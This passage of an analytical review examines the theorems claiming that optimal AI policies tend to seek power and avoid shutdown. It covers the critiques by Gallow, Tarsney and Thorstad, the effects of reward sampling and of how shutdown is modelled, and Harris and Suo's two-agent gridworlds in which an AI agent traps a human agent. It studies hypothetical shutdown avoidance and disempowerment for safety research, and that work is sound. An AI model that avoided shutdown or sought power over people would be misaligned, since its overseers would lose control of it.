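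An agent may also pass through a state without staying in it. The paper's example is a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. The corollary implies that most average-optimal robots won't idle on that spot forever, but they may well cross it. If a state is terminal, agents that tend not to end up there also tend not to go there, but this doesn't follow for other states.

Turner and colleagues also left open how the strength of the tendency depends on the number of swaps that work. In the Pac-Man table, swapping the ghost with the cherry guarantees only an even split, and also swapping it with the apple raises the guarantee to two-thirds. They asked whether an environment with a million suitable swaps must have a stronger tendency than one with a single swap, but didn't answer this in the 2021 version of their paper. The question is easy in the nine-cell example because every resting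 place is a single state, and any two can trade rewards without affecting the rest. When the long-run patterns overlap, the only way to find the strength of the tendency may be to solve a sample of reward functions numerically.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. The theorems contain no quantity called resources and no second agent with interests of its own. A modeller could include other people in the environment as part of what determines the next state, but would then have to show that states where the agent has taken their resources lead to more long-run patterns than states where it hasn't. The paper acknowledges that there is not yet a formal understanding of if, when or why agents that seek POWER disempower others.

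### Biases and guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving their own desires, and making choices that give them more choices later. He didn't find biases towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligent machines are likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

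His assumptions are close to IID reward sampling. The agent values each possible world independently of the others, and the values are spread symmetrically around a common average. In a single choice between two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. A bias appears only when there are more than two options, and it can be small. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, two others are each a coin toss between two different outcomes, and all five values are drawn from the same normal distribution. The certain option is best about 36.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent without bias.

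The tendency to enter the grid is much larger but consistent with his analysis. An agent that cares only about where it ends up has ten plans at the start, each leading to a different resting place. Every plan is equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin by entering the grid. Entering the grid can therefore be the best first move in 90 per cent of cases, even when there is little or no preference between individual plans.

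In a discussion of his draft, Gallow pointed out that two of his biases can conflict. An action that leaves more choices for later has more plans that could turn out best, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a given decision. His assumptions do settle the case of shutdown, which is a single plan. Compared with any one plan for staying on, shutdown is better for half of all random desires, and further plans for staying on can only reduce its chance of being the best. Shutdown is therefore optimal for at most half of all random desires, however unpredictable the alternative is, though that unpredictability can shrink the majority that avoids shutdown. When both actions lead to several plans, it remains an open question which bias is stronger.

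Gallow is right that random desires yield biases rather than guarantees, and his point is consistent with the theorems. In the nine-cell example, one agent in ten goes straight to shutdown because doing so is optimal under its reward function.

### Choices that the theorems don't rank

The theorems give no result when neither action's futures contain a copy of the other's. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues that this is a deep limitation and not just a gap in the current proofs. He considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function over final outcomes, and makes only three assumptions about the distribution: every permutation of the utilities is equally likely, every range of utility functions has some chance of occurring, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

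His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost raises one outcome of the agent's choice to a probability of 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other nine perfect prefers the veto, because it then gets a perfect outcome for certain instead of with probability 11/12. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and the other nine worthless prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. His assumptions allow nearly all agents to be of the first kind, in which case nearly all choose the veto, or of the second, in which case nearly all choose the boost. So no ranking of the two options can predict what most agents will do without more information about their goals.

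In an environment that offers this kind of choice, a researcher could get a large majority for either option by changing the shape of the reward distribution, while still treating every state alike. The count would then depend as much on the distribution as on the environment. However, no distribution that treats all states alike can produce a majority for shutdown over the nine-cell grid, because the grid contains a copy of shutdown.

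Tarsney also gives a reason to expect survival that doesn't rely on counting. An agent that stays on could do nothing, which would lead to the same outcome as being switched off. Staying on therefore gives it every option that shutdown does, and usually more. He admits that this involves some idealisation. The argument fails in the nine-cell example, where an agent that stays in the grid can never collect the reward for shutdown. It fits an agent that cares about the outside world and is indifferent to whether it is running.

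He concludes that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this may be of limited use for prediction, since real options often involve trade-offs that no general notion of power can rank. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. With nearly every goal, an agent does better to pursue such power than to settle for limited influence, unless the pursuit requires very large sacrifices or the agent already expects a very good outcome without it.

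### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the mathematics but disputes that it can support arguments for catastrophic risk. Those arguments depend on the claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain aims so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems show only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. As an analogy, he says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it even if he could get away with it.

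Thorstad develops the objection in his June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he argues that resistance to shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument. Such resistance would explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to try. POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that position for a goal such as saving the whales.

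Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theory can support this claim if the model includes a person reaching for an off switch and an action that prevents the shutdown, because that action avoids a terminal state and the corollary can then apply. But preventing one shutdown may require no more than moving out of reach. Concluding that agents would take control of people requires assuming either that control is the best available way to stay on or that it opens up more long-run patterns than leaving people alone does, and neither assumption follows from the theorems.

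One agent can also have power without reducing another's. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone is so deferential that each person could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the conditions for this to future work.

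Thorstad's other main objection is to the use of orbits. He takes the eight-state environment and describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it prefers to shut down. Most rearrangements of its values would favour avoiding shutdown, and as γ approaches 1, shutdown is the single best outcome in only about 19 per cent of them. But he argues that the agent acts on the values it has, so the rearrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He sees no reason to believe that about a capable agent trained with reasonable care. As an analogy, he says that he would help an old lady across the street, and that the many ways he could harm her instead don't make him likely to choose one.

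This objection applies to inferences about deployed systems, whose designers choose rewards for a purpose, but not to the prediction for the experiment. The experimenter draws rewards independently from one distribution, so every rearrangement is equally likely and counting them gives the correct probabilities. The experiment can therefore confirm the 1 in 10 figure, but it can't show how often a designer's reward function would favour avoiding shutdown.

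Turner and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. In a footnote, they say that "most" counts every member of an orbit equally, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others. They expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only without prior information, and note that such information exists because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may still be hard to find a member of the orbit that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They make no claim about when power-seeking by large AI systems could become plausible, and say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

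## How reward functions are sampled and how shutdown is modelled

The theorems take the environment and the reward distribution as given, but an experimenter has to choose both. In the nine-cell example, these choices alone can move the share of optimal agents that avoid shutdown from 0 to 100 per cent. (The nine-cell figures below are the author's calculations. Except where a discount factor appears, they concern optimal policies with γ close to 1.)

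### What gets its own random number

Turner and colleagues let the rewards in IID sampling follow any distribution, and note that the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 gives the maximum-entropy version, which builds in the least information. Their worked values and Harris's maps both use this version. It suits a researcher who knows nothing about the agent's goal, but it's an odd way to model goals. Because each state's reward is drawn independently, an agent may value one spot on the floor highly and be indifferent to the spot beside it. The number of states in a region therefore largely determines how many agents want to be there, as with the 90 per cent that enter the grid.

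A sparse reward function gives nonzero reward to a few states and zero to the rest. This is closer to an ordinary task, where only one or two things are worth reaching. Turner and colleagues use the extreme case, a reward of 1 in a single state, to illustrate their definitions. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also uses sparse rewards, to favour simple goals.

If a single reward of 1 is placed on the start, the agent is indifferent about entering the grid. The reported share of agents that enter therefore depends on how the solver breaks ties, and could range from 82 to 91 per cent. With two positive rewards of random size, at least one is on a resting place, so there are no ties and the share is 90 per cent.

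Sparse rewards can also make trained agents behave differently from optimal ones. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If the agent gets reward only in the opening state, staying there is optimal, and any reasonable learning algorithm will train it to do so. Finishing the game is optimal if only the end is rewarded, but they noted in 2022 that most algorithms couldn't solve a version with such sparse reward.

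Rewards can also depend on what the agent observes. Turner and Tadepalli consider all reward functions that assign a number to the screen shown at step 1,000, and ask whether the agent will have left the first room by then. The screen displays the score and the items held as well as the room, so many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If there are at least n times as many, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying, for an agent that reaches the screen with the highest reward. This assumes that two screens with slightly different scores can have very different rewards.

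Observations can also merge states. Suppose the agents in the nine-cell example can sense only whether they are on or off, and their rewards depend only on that. Each agent then has only two rewards to compare after the first move, one for being on and one for being off, and half the agents shut down.

The fourth scheme assigns random weights to features of the situation. Turner and Tadepalli weight the four kinds of item in Montezuma's Revenge: keys, swords, torches and amulets. A reward function might give a reward of 5 for each sword and 2 for each key that the agent holds at the end. Using this scheme means assuming that the agent's goal concerns a few things that a designer could plausibly list, and that the agent is indifferent to everything else on the screen.

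The first room contains a key, and the three rooms to its right add a sword. If the weights are positive and all different, as in the case Turner and Tadepalli consider, an optimal agent that can reach these rooms will always leave the first room, because a sword and a key are worth more than a key alone. But if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, half the agents dislike swords and have no reason to go. If rewards were instead assigned randomly to screens, nearly all the agents would leave.

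The nine-cell result also changes when reward depends on features. If one row of the grid is red, one green and one blue, shutdown counts as a fourth colour, and reward depends only on colour, 75 per cent of agents enter the grid. If shutdown has no colour, its reward is zero. With colour weights between −1 and 1, shutdown is then best only if all three weights are negative, which happens for one agent in eight.

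Finally, the reward can depend on the whole history, as it would for an agent that cares how a result came about. Suppose each agent makes its first choice and ten more moves, then receives one reward for its complete sequence of states, and the reward for each possible sequence is sampled IID. Only one sequence begins with shutdown, while 492,803 begin with entering the grid, so almost every optimal agent enters the grid.

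The result changes if histories also record the agent's attempted actions. In this version, the agent can attempt any of five actions at every step after the first choice. A blocked move in the grid leaves the agent where it is, and actions attempted after shutdown have no effect. Each branch then contains 5¹⁰ histories, or about 9.8 million, and half the agents shut down. Critics of the POWER theory have used histories of this kind to argue that its predictions depend on how the modeller describes the world.

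### What the agent receives after shutdown

Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a terminal state with its own reward, which the agent collects on every later step. A researcher could instead end the episode at shutdown, so all later reward is zero. The table gives the share of farsighted optimal agents for which shutdown is best.

| Range of the uniform IID rewards | Shutdown's own reward repeats for ever | The episode ends and later reward is zero |
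|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 10% | about 0.2% |
| −1 to 0 | 10% | 100% |

When the reward repeats, the range makes no difference, because each of the ten resting places is still equally likely to be the best.

When shutdown ends the episode, lowering the rewards only hurts agents that stay on. A farsighted agent compares the reward of the best grid cell with the zero it gets from shutting down. It therefore shuts down 0 per cent of the time when all rewards are positive and 100 per cent of the time when all are negative. With rewards from −1 to 1, each cell has an even chance of being negative, and shutdown is best only if all nine are, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁹, or 1 in 512. To bring shutdown back up to 10 per cent, about 77 per cent of the reward range would have to lie below zero.

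The 100 per cent figure is consistent with the theorems. With shutdown fixed at zero, the rewards are no longer IID, so the experimenter's distribution is only one of several in its orbit. In the last row of the table, the orbit has eleven members, one for each state that could have the fixed zero while the others get random rewards between −1 and 0. If a grid cell has the zero, every farsighted optimal agent enters the grid. If the start state has it, 90 per cent do. Ten of the eleven distributions therefore favour the grid, and the only exception is the experimenter's, in which shutdown has the zero.

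*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves the same effect for a universal agent, an idealised maximiser of expected reward. In its model, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. This is equivalent to a death state with a reward of zero. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. The paper concludes that, in a sense, "the reward range parameterises a universal agent's self-preservation drive". A modeller who adds an explicit death state can set its reward separately.

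In training, the choice between the two models can be accidental. Q-learning adjusts its estimate for an action towards the reward received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. When an episode ends there is no next state, so the code normally uses zero for that estimate. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) describes this as standard practice, but warns that zero is too low if all rewards are positive and too high if they are all negative. In the second case, it can drive an agent back to endings that count as failures.

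The reward function at the start of the nine-cell example gives shutdown a reward of 0.8. At γ = 0.9, shutdown was the better choice because the agent collected that reward at every step, for a total of 7.2 against about 6.3 for the grid. If the code ends the episode on arrival, the agent collects the 0.8 only once, the total for shutdown falls to 0.72, and entering the grid becomes optimal. An experimenter who had intended the first model would count this agent as avoiding shutdown, although its choice changed only because the code gave it a different problem.

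Researchers have run into this repeatedly in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's demonstrations, often by inferring a reward function. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) distinguishes survival bias, which comes from positive rewards, from termination bias, which comes from negative ones. Both arise because the terminal state has an implicit reward of zero. One repair, described in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), sends the agent to an absorbing state after the final step and learns a reward for that state. If r is the reward at the final step and a is the reward for the absorbing state, the return from the final step is

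r + γa + γ²a + γ³a + …

This is the first model of shutdown, except that the reward comes from learning instead of a random draw.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for such algorithms, includes two tasks that reveal the bias. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode early. All rewards are +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well on the negative task and badly on the positive one, so running only the negative task could miss the bias.

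A study of random rewards could use the same check by drawing rewards first from 0 to 1 and then from −1 to 0. Under the first model, the optimal share is the same for both ranges, so a large change in the trained share would be a reason to inspect how the code handles termination. A learning failure could also cause such a change, since the size and sign of rewards can affect training. The 2023 paper's remedy would be unsuitable here because it deliberately underestimates the value after termination, whatever the rewards. The algorithm itself would then encourage the behaviour the experiment is meant to count.

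### Whether the list of states is arbitrary

IID sampling requires a list of states, and critics have argued that the list depends on the modeller's taste. Turner responds to two versions of this objection in *MDPs are not subjective*.

In the first example, a student records every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Situations that used to be the same state are now different states if the student reached them by different actions. The state graph becomes a tree in which every action leads to a state the agent has never visited and every state has the same number of branches. Under IID rewards, the future is then equally good on average from every state, so all states have the same POWER. (If the tree is finite, this is true of states at the same depth, which is enough for comparing two actions.) The tendency to keep options open therefore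 disappears, even though nothing about the student's life has changed.

The second version concerns a single terminal state, which might be a million different states that look the same to people. If there were a million separate shutdown states, only about one optimal agent in 110,000 would enter the nine-cell grid.

Turner writes that he used to accept this argument but now thinks it is wrong. He argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics jointly determine the model. A policy takes an observation, such as a camera image or a Pac-Man screen, and outputs an action. The designer's encoding of observations and actions therefore defines an interface between the agent and its environment. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, this interface fixes the states and transitions of the MDP.

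On this view, claiming that Pac-Man's game-over screen is "5 googolplex" states implies that a reward function could give those states different rewards. This is a testable claim about the encoding, and it is false for an ordinary encoding of Pac-Man. Turner agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

This answers the charge of subjectivity well, since a critic can't change an agent's optimal policy by redescribing its environment. But it doesn't make the tendency to avoid shutdown universal. Two agents in the same room can have different encodings, and IID rewards can remove the tendency in an agent whose state includes a complete log of attempted actions. The log must keep recording different attempted actions after shutdown, because otherwise shutdown leads to a single history while staying on leads to millions.

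The log has no effect on what is optimal if the experimenter draws rewards for the eleven original states and gives the same reward to all states that differ only in what the log contains. In that case, again 90 per cent of agents enter the grid. Listing more states changes the prediction only if the reward functions assign them different rewards.

Turner's reply doesn't rule out Dreamland, because Thorstad proposes building the extra harmless states into the environment. But if the rewards depend on features that all dream states share, Dreamland counts as one resting place, however many states it contains. Anyone who expects sophisticated agents to value the dream states alike is therefore, in effect, preferring a sampling scheme based on features.

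Turner's reply also leaves open how to model shutdown. An agent that is really off receives no observations, so its encoding can't determine what reward it gets afterwards. Whoever writes the model or the training code has to choose that reward.

### Designers don't draw rewards at random

Real reward functions are usually short rules about things the designer cares about, such as points or items collected, because a designer can't write a separate number for every screen of a video game. They also reflect how the task should end. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* treats positive rewards as unsuitable for tasks the agent should finish and negative rewards as unsuitable for tasks where it should survive.

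Designers' mistakes aren't random either. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the top of the red brick, and the system learned to stand the brick on end. In another case, an agent had to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. Both reward functions are close to what the designers wanted and fail in ways people can explain afterwards. Drawing each state's reward independently would almost never produce either of them.

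In his 2024 paper, Thorstad calls the neglect of such facts designer neutrality. He argues that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. A theorem about what happens when designers use no judgement shows at most that they should use some. He accepts that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says this claim needs its own argument.

The objection is correct about forecasts, which would need a distribution over the reward functions that designers actually write, including their typical errors.

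The counting argument can still apply when the reward functions are restricted. Turner and Tadepalli state a version that counts only an allowed set of reward functions, provided the swaps never produce a function outside that set. If designers might reward either keys or swords, swapping the two weights gives another reward function they might write, so the argument can apply. But if they would never reward the game-over screen, swapping its reward with another screen's can produce a function outside the set. The theorem then gives no guarantee, though agents might still avoid the game-over screen simply because nobody rewards it.

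Random rewards are more useful for isolating the environment's effect. Turner and colleagues mention cases where someone knows the environment but not the exact reward, for example because designers have added extra rewards to speed up learning, or because the details of a future agent are unknown. IID sampling then gives a baseline that favours no state in advance, so any preference shared by most optimal agents comes from the environment's layout.

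A researcher can test this by keeping the sampling scheme fixed and changing the layout. When shutdown has its own repeating reward, 50 per cent of farsighted optimal agents avoid shutdown in a one-cell grid, 80 per cent in a 2 by 2 grid and 90 per cent in a 3 by 3 grid. When the episode ends at shutdown and rewards lie between 0 and 1, 100 per cent avoid shutdown in all three grids, even the one-cell grid, where staying on offers no more options than shutting down.

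## Gridworld studies that compute optimal policies

The 3 by 3 grid is simple enough to analyse by hand. In a maze, one part rarely matches another step for step, so the theorems often can't rank its cells by POWER, and researchers have to compute each cell's POWER instead. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this at Gladstone AI, an AI safety start-up, in their 2022 series *Experiments in instrumental convergence*. They began with a single agent, then asked whether AIs that learn faster than humans would compete with humans by default. They computed all the policies by value iteration, even where the posts use "train".

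### Mapping POWER over a grid

The single-agent computation has five steps.

1. Fix the layout and the discount factor. In each cell, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring open cell.
2. Draw a reward for each cell, uniformly between 0 and 1 and independently of the others.
3. Run value iteration on this reward function. One run gives the optimal value of every cell.
4. Subtract each cell's own reward from its value and rescale the result, as the POWER formula requires.
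5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new rewards, average the results for each cell, and colour the grid by the averages.

The averages are subject to sampling error. In the 3 by 3 grid with γ close to 1, the best of the nine rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so estimating each cell's POWER from 10,000 reward functions would give a standard error of about 0.001. Comparisons between cells are more precise because all the cells share the same reward functions, and a draw with high rewards raises all their values together.

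On the 3 by 3 grid, the resulting map matches the values worked out earlier, with the most POWER at the centre and the least at the corners.

Harris then used a 7 by 7 maze with 31 open cells. At γ = 0.01, the agent effectively considers only its next step, and POWER is about the same at all cells of the same type, whether dead end, corridor or junction. In the formula, each type's level depends on the number of cells the agent can choose from. Counting the cell it is already in, it has two choices at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction. The highest of two, three and four uniform draws averages 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 respectively.

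### What a longer planning horizon changes

Harris compares two junctions in the maze that each offer four moves. From one, the agent needs at least 10 steps to reach the bottom right. From the other, it can reach any cell in at most 7. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, the highest values shifted from junctions all over the maze to a few cells near its middle. He found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells shaped like a robot's face, where POWER depends mostly on nearby openings at low γ and on the overall layout at high γ.

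Harris describes this as POWER becoming more concentrated. That is true of the ranking, but the maps can mislead readers about the size of the differences, because the colours on each map run from its own lowest value to its own highest. As in the nine-cell example, the POWER of every cell on a map approaches the same limit as γ approaches 1 (about 0.97 for the maze and 0.995 for the robot face), so the differences between cells shrink towards zero. In the nine-cell example, the difference in POWER between the centre and a corner falls from about 0.083 when γ is close to 0 to about 0.002 at γ = 0.99.

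At the end of the first post, Harris suggests that if POWER converges on fewer cells as agents become more far-sighted, several such agents might end up competing for those cells. He adds that single-agent experiments can't support a firm conclusion. The shrinking differences in POWER between cells are a reason to doubt the suggestion, since a far-sighted agent gives up very little by leaving the central cells to another agent.

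### A slow human and a fast AI

With two agents, the value of a position depends on what the other agent does. One could assume that both agents play optimally against each other, in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own policy. But there may be several equilibria with different values, in which case POWER is not uniquely defined.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, avoid this problem by optimising the agents one after the other. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They first compute the human agent's optimal policy for its reward function while the AI agent moves at random, which represents people adapting to a natural world before the AI exists. They then freeze the human agent's policy and compute the AI agent's optimal policy against it, assuming that the AI learns so fast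 that the human's policy barely changes in the meantime. Finally, they calculate the reward each agent can expect from every state and average it over many pairs of reward functions.

Only the AI agent's final policy is optimal in the world where POWER is measured. The human agent's policy was optimal while the AI agent moved at random, and it stays fixed when the AI agent's policy changes. Harris acknowledges that the human agent's score is therefore a looser quantity than POWER as Turner and colleagues define it. He also told a commenter that the set-up usefully models the limit in which AI is far ahead of people, but not the period before that.

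A state now consists of both agents' positions, so the 3 by 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent has its own reward for each state. The agents move at the same time, and in the first experiments they can occupy the same cell, so neither can block the other.

The study uses two correlations. The reward correlation measures how similar the two agents' goals are. It is 1 if the agents always receive the same reward and 0 if their rewards are independent. The POWER correlation compares the agents' POWER across all the states. If it is positive, states that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and if it is negative, they tend to be bad for the other.

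With identical rewards, the POWER correlation is exactly 1 because both agents collect the same reward at every step. The human agent's POWER is 0.9206 when it is in a corner and the AI agent is in the centre, and 0.9139 when they swap positions. The human agent therefore benefits slightly more from the AI agent's freedom of movement than from its own. Harris attributes this to the AI agent being more capable of pursuing their shared goal.

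With independent rewards, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.5. The human agent has less POWER when the AI agent is in the centre, while the AI agent's POWER hardly depends on where the human agent is. The agents' goals are unrelated, but their rankings of the states conflict, which Harris calls "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Harris then looked for the reward correlation at which the conflict disappears. To produce a correlation of 0.2, for example, the program gives the two agents identical reward functions with probability 0.2 and independent ones otherwise. The POWER correlation changes from negative to positive at a reward correlation of about 0.2, and he concludes that the human has to make a real effort at alignment just to reach neutrality.

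The figure of 0.2 describes a population in which one AI in five has exactly the human's goal and the other four have unrelated goals. The neutral point could be higher or lower for an AI whose goal partly resembles the human's. Harris notes that the result depends strongly on this way of mixing the reward functions. He also warns against using reward correlation to judge alignment in real applications. Two reward functions can be highly correlated overall even if the AI's best states are among the human's worst, and an optimising AI would seek those states.

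### Why unrelated goals conflict

Surprisingly, the agents' interests conflict even though neither can obstruct the other. Harris and Suo explain in a footnote that every pair of positions has its own random reward, so the human agent faces a completely different set of rewards each time the AI agent moves. Each agent therefore cares where the other one stands, even though their reward functions are independent of each other.

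The effect can be worked out by hand for very short-sighted agents. The AI agent knows the human agent's policy and therefore its next move. If the AI agent has m moves, it picks the best of m rewards, and its POWER is m/(m + 1) wherever the human agent is. The human agent doesn't know which of those m moves the AI agent will make, so it averages the rewards over them for each of its own moves and picks the move with the highest average. An average of five random rewards varies less than an average of three, so the best of several averages tends to be lower when the AI agent has five moves than when it has three.

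When the human agent is in the centre of the 3 by 3 grid, moving the AI agent from a corner to the centre gives it five moves instead of three. This raises the AI agent's POWER from 0.75 to 0.83 and lowers the human agent's from about 0.69 to 0.65.

The same reasoning fits the maze results. At γ = 0.1, Harris and Suo report a POWER of 0.680 for the human agent when the AI agent is in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI agent is at a junction and the human agent is in the same position as before. If the human agent has four moves, the hand calculation gives about 0.67 and 0.65.

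In this short-sighted case, the AI agent's optimisation does the human agent no harm. The AI agent's rewards are unrelated to the human agent's, so from the human agent's point of view its choice is no different from a random move. The human agent would have the same POWER if the AI agent had never been optimised. What costs it POWER is that it can't predict its neighbour, and a neighbour that tossed coins would be just as costly. (With longer horizons this equivalence need not hold, because the AI agent can plan around the human agent's fixed policy.)

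The conflict also depends on how the experimenter samples rewards. Suppose each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could still share cells. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position. Since the states include every combination of the two positions exactly once, the correlation between the two agents' POWER would be zero at every discount factor. The value of −0.5 therefore comes from giving each pair of positions its own reward.

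Assigning rewards to joint states is a simple way to represent an agent that cares what other agents do to the world, as agents with preferences about the world as a whole often will. But when these rewards are drawn independently, a single step by a neighbour can turn an agent's best cell into its worst, and few human goals work that way. A claim about what happens "by default" needs an argument that this reward distribution is the right default, and the series doesn't provide one.

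### When the agents can block each other

In the third post, Harris and Suo forbid the agents to occupy the same cell, which reduces the number of states in the maze from 961 to 930. They keep the rewards independent and compare the POWER correlations with and without the rule.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

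Blocking reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents. Two agents in neighbouring cells each lose a move, so both have less POWER there, which raises the correlation. Blocking lowers the human agent's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640 when the AI agent is right beside it in the corridor, but only from 0.653 to 0.651 when the AI agent is at the junction.

Harris and Suo say that the agents collaborate to avoid each other. Their results show only that positions next to each other are worth less to both agents on average. They didn't count how often the agents stayed apart, and an agent whose best reward was next to the other agent would still go there.

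For far-sighted agents, blocking makes the conflict worse because the AI agent can trap the human agent in the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. Harris mentioned this trap in his reply about bargaining. The AI agent has its highest POWER when the human agent is in that corridor and the AI agent is close enough to close it off. The human agent's POWER is much lower in the same states. The trap is probably valuable because the AI agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions, so some control over the human agent's position gives it more outcomes to choose from.

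The human agent's design also makes it easy to exploit. Its policy was optimal against an AI agent that moved at random, which would rarely stay at the corridor's entrance for long. A human agent that could adapt might keep out of the corridor. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that the AI agent's initial policy affected the results fairly strongly, though they didn't publish the data. If the AI agent followed a fixed rule at first instead of moving at random, the human agent tended to be even easier to exploit later. Harris and Suo recommended studying this effect systematically.

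They also mention, again without data, that signs of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. This change is between separate computations with different discount factors. The study doesn't observe any agent as it learns, so the change doesn't show an agent suddenly discovering a strategy.

The table gives little support to the idea that far-sighted agents compete more because POWER is concentrated in fewer cells. The correlation is weaker at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.1 when the agents can share cells, and the same at both when they can't. In this maze, the far-sighted agents' extra conflict comes from one corridor that the AI agent can close, so a maze without dead ends might give a different result. The correlation also doesn't measure how much POWER is at stake. It could be −0.45 even if the AI agent's position changed the human agent's POWER by only a thousandth.

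### Evidence about value and evidence about behaviour

Harris's claim of direct experimental evidence holds for only part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the part about whether some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals. The POWER maps show which positions are useful on average, and by how much, for particular layouts and one way of drawing rewards. They are experimental in the sense that a numerical simulation is.

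The thesis also predicts that many agents will pursue those aims, but a POWER map doesn't record what agents do, such as how many pass through a junction or stay there. The computed policies could supply these counts for optimal agents, while getting them for trained agents would require training agents.

Harris's interpretation depends heavily on the policies being optimal. In a footnote on value iteration, he accepts that reward is not, in general, what an agent really aims at. He argues that the distinction makes no difference here, because a randomly drawn reward function almost always has only one optimal policy once the environment and discount factor are fixed. The reward function then fully accounts for the agent's actions, so one may as well call it the agent's goal. This reasoning is sound for the single-agent maps, but it doesn't extend to a policy learned by trial and error, because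 the agent's behaviour then also depends on what it happened to experience and on the learning algorithm.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* criticises the theorems for assuming that an agent maximises, or has learned to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards for each moment. The gridworld computations share this assumption because value iteration computes such a sum. Running it on more mazes therefore can't show whether the results hold for other kinds of goals.

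Publicity for the work went beyond the results. A podcast episode hosted by Gladstone co-founder Jeremie Harris, Towards Data Science's *New Research*, was headlined with the claim that advanced AI may tend to seek power by default. At the end of their series, the researchers more cautiously described their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They ran hundreds of experiments but had room to present only a handful, so readers can't tell how typical the published mazes are.

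Harris and Suo released their code as POWERplay, a Python toolkit that computes POWER for one or two agents. The last post in *Experiments in instrumental convergence* introduces it. The toolkit can reproduce every figure in the series and comes with saved results for comparison. Its developers expected a graduate student who knew some Python to start reproducing the experiments within an hour.

Rerunning the published examples would test the arithmetic and the sampling error. It would be more informative to repeat the two-agent experiment with each agent's reward depending only on its own cell. The POWER correlation should then be zero, apart from sampling error, if the agents can share cells, and any correlation that appears when they can't would be due only to the agents blocking each other. To get evidence about learning, researchers would need to replace value iteration with a learning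 algorithm, keep the same grids and reward functions, and compare each trained policy with the optimal one.

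## How learning algorithms depart from optimal policies

Repeating the gridworld experiments with agents that learn could change the results, because the agents might never find the options that an optimal policy would use, or the algorithm itself might favour one branch regardless of the rewards. Theorems about optimal policies cover neither case. Turner and Tadepalli found that a property weaker than optimality, which they call retargetability, produces the same tendency to seek power. Their work is theoretical, and they trained no agents.

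(The nine-cell figures below are the author's illustrations, not results of training runs. Unless the text says otherwise, they assume IID rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ close to 1.)

### Retargetability

A decision procedure takes an input and gives each outcome a probability. For a training algorithm, the input is a reward function and the outcome is what the trained policy ends up doing. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n ways to rearrange every input that favours A, and the rearrangements meet three conditions:

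1. Each one makes B more likely than A.
2. Each one produces an input from the allowed set, for example a reward function that a designer might write.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same input, even if they start from different inputs.

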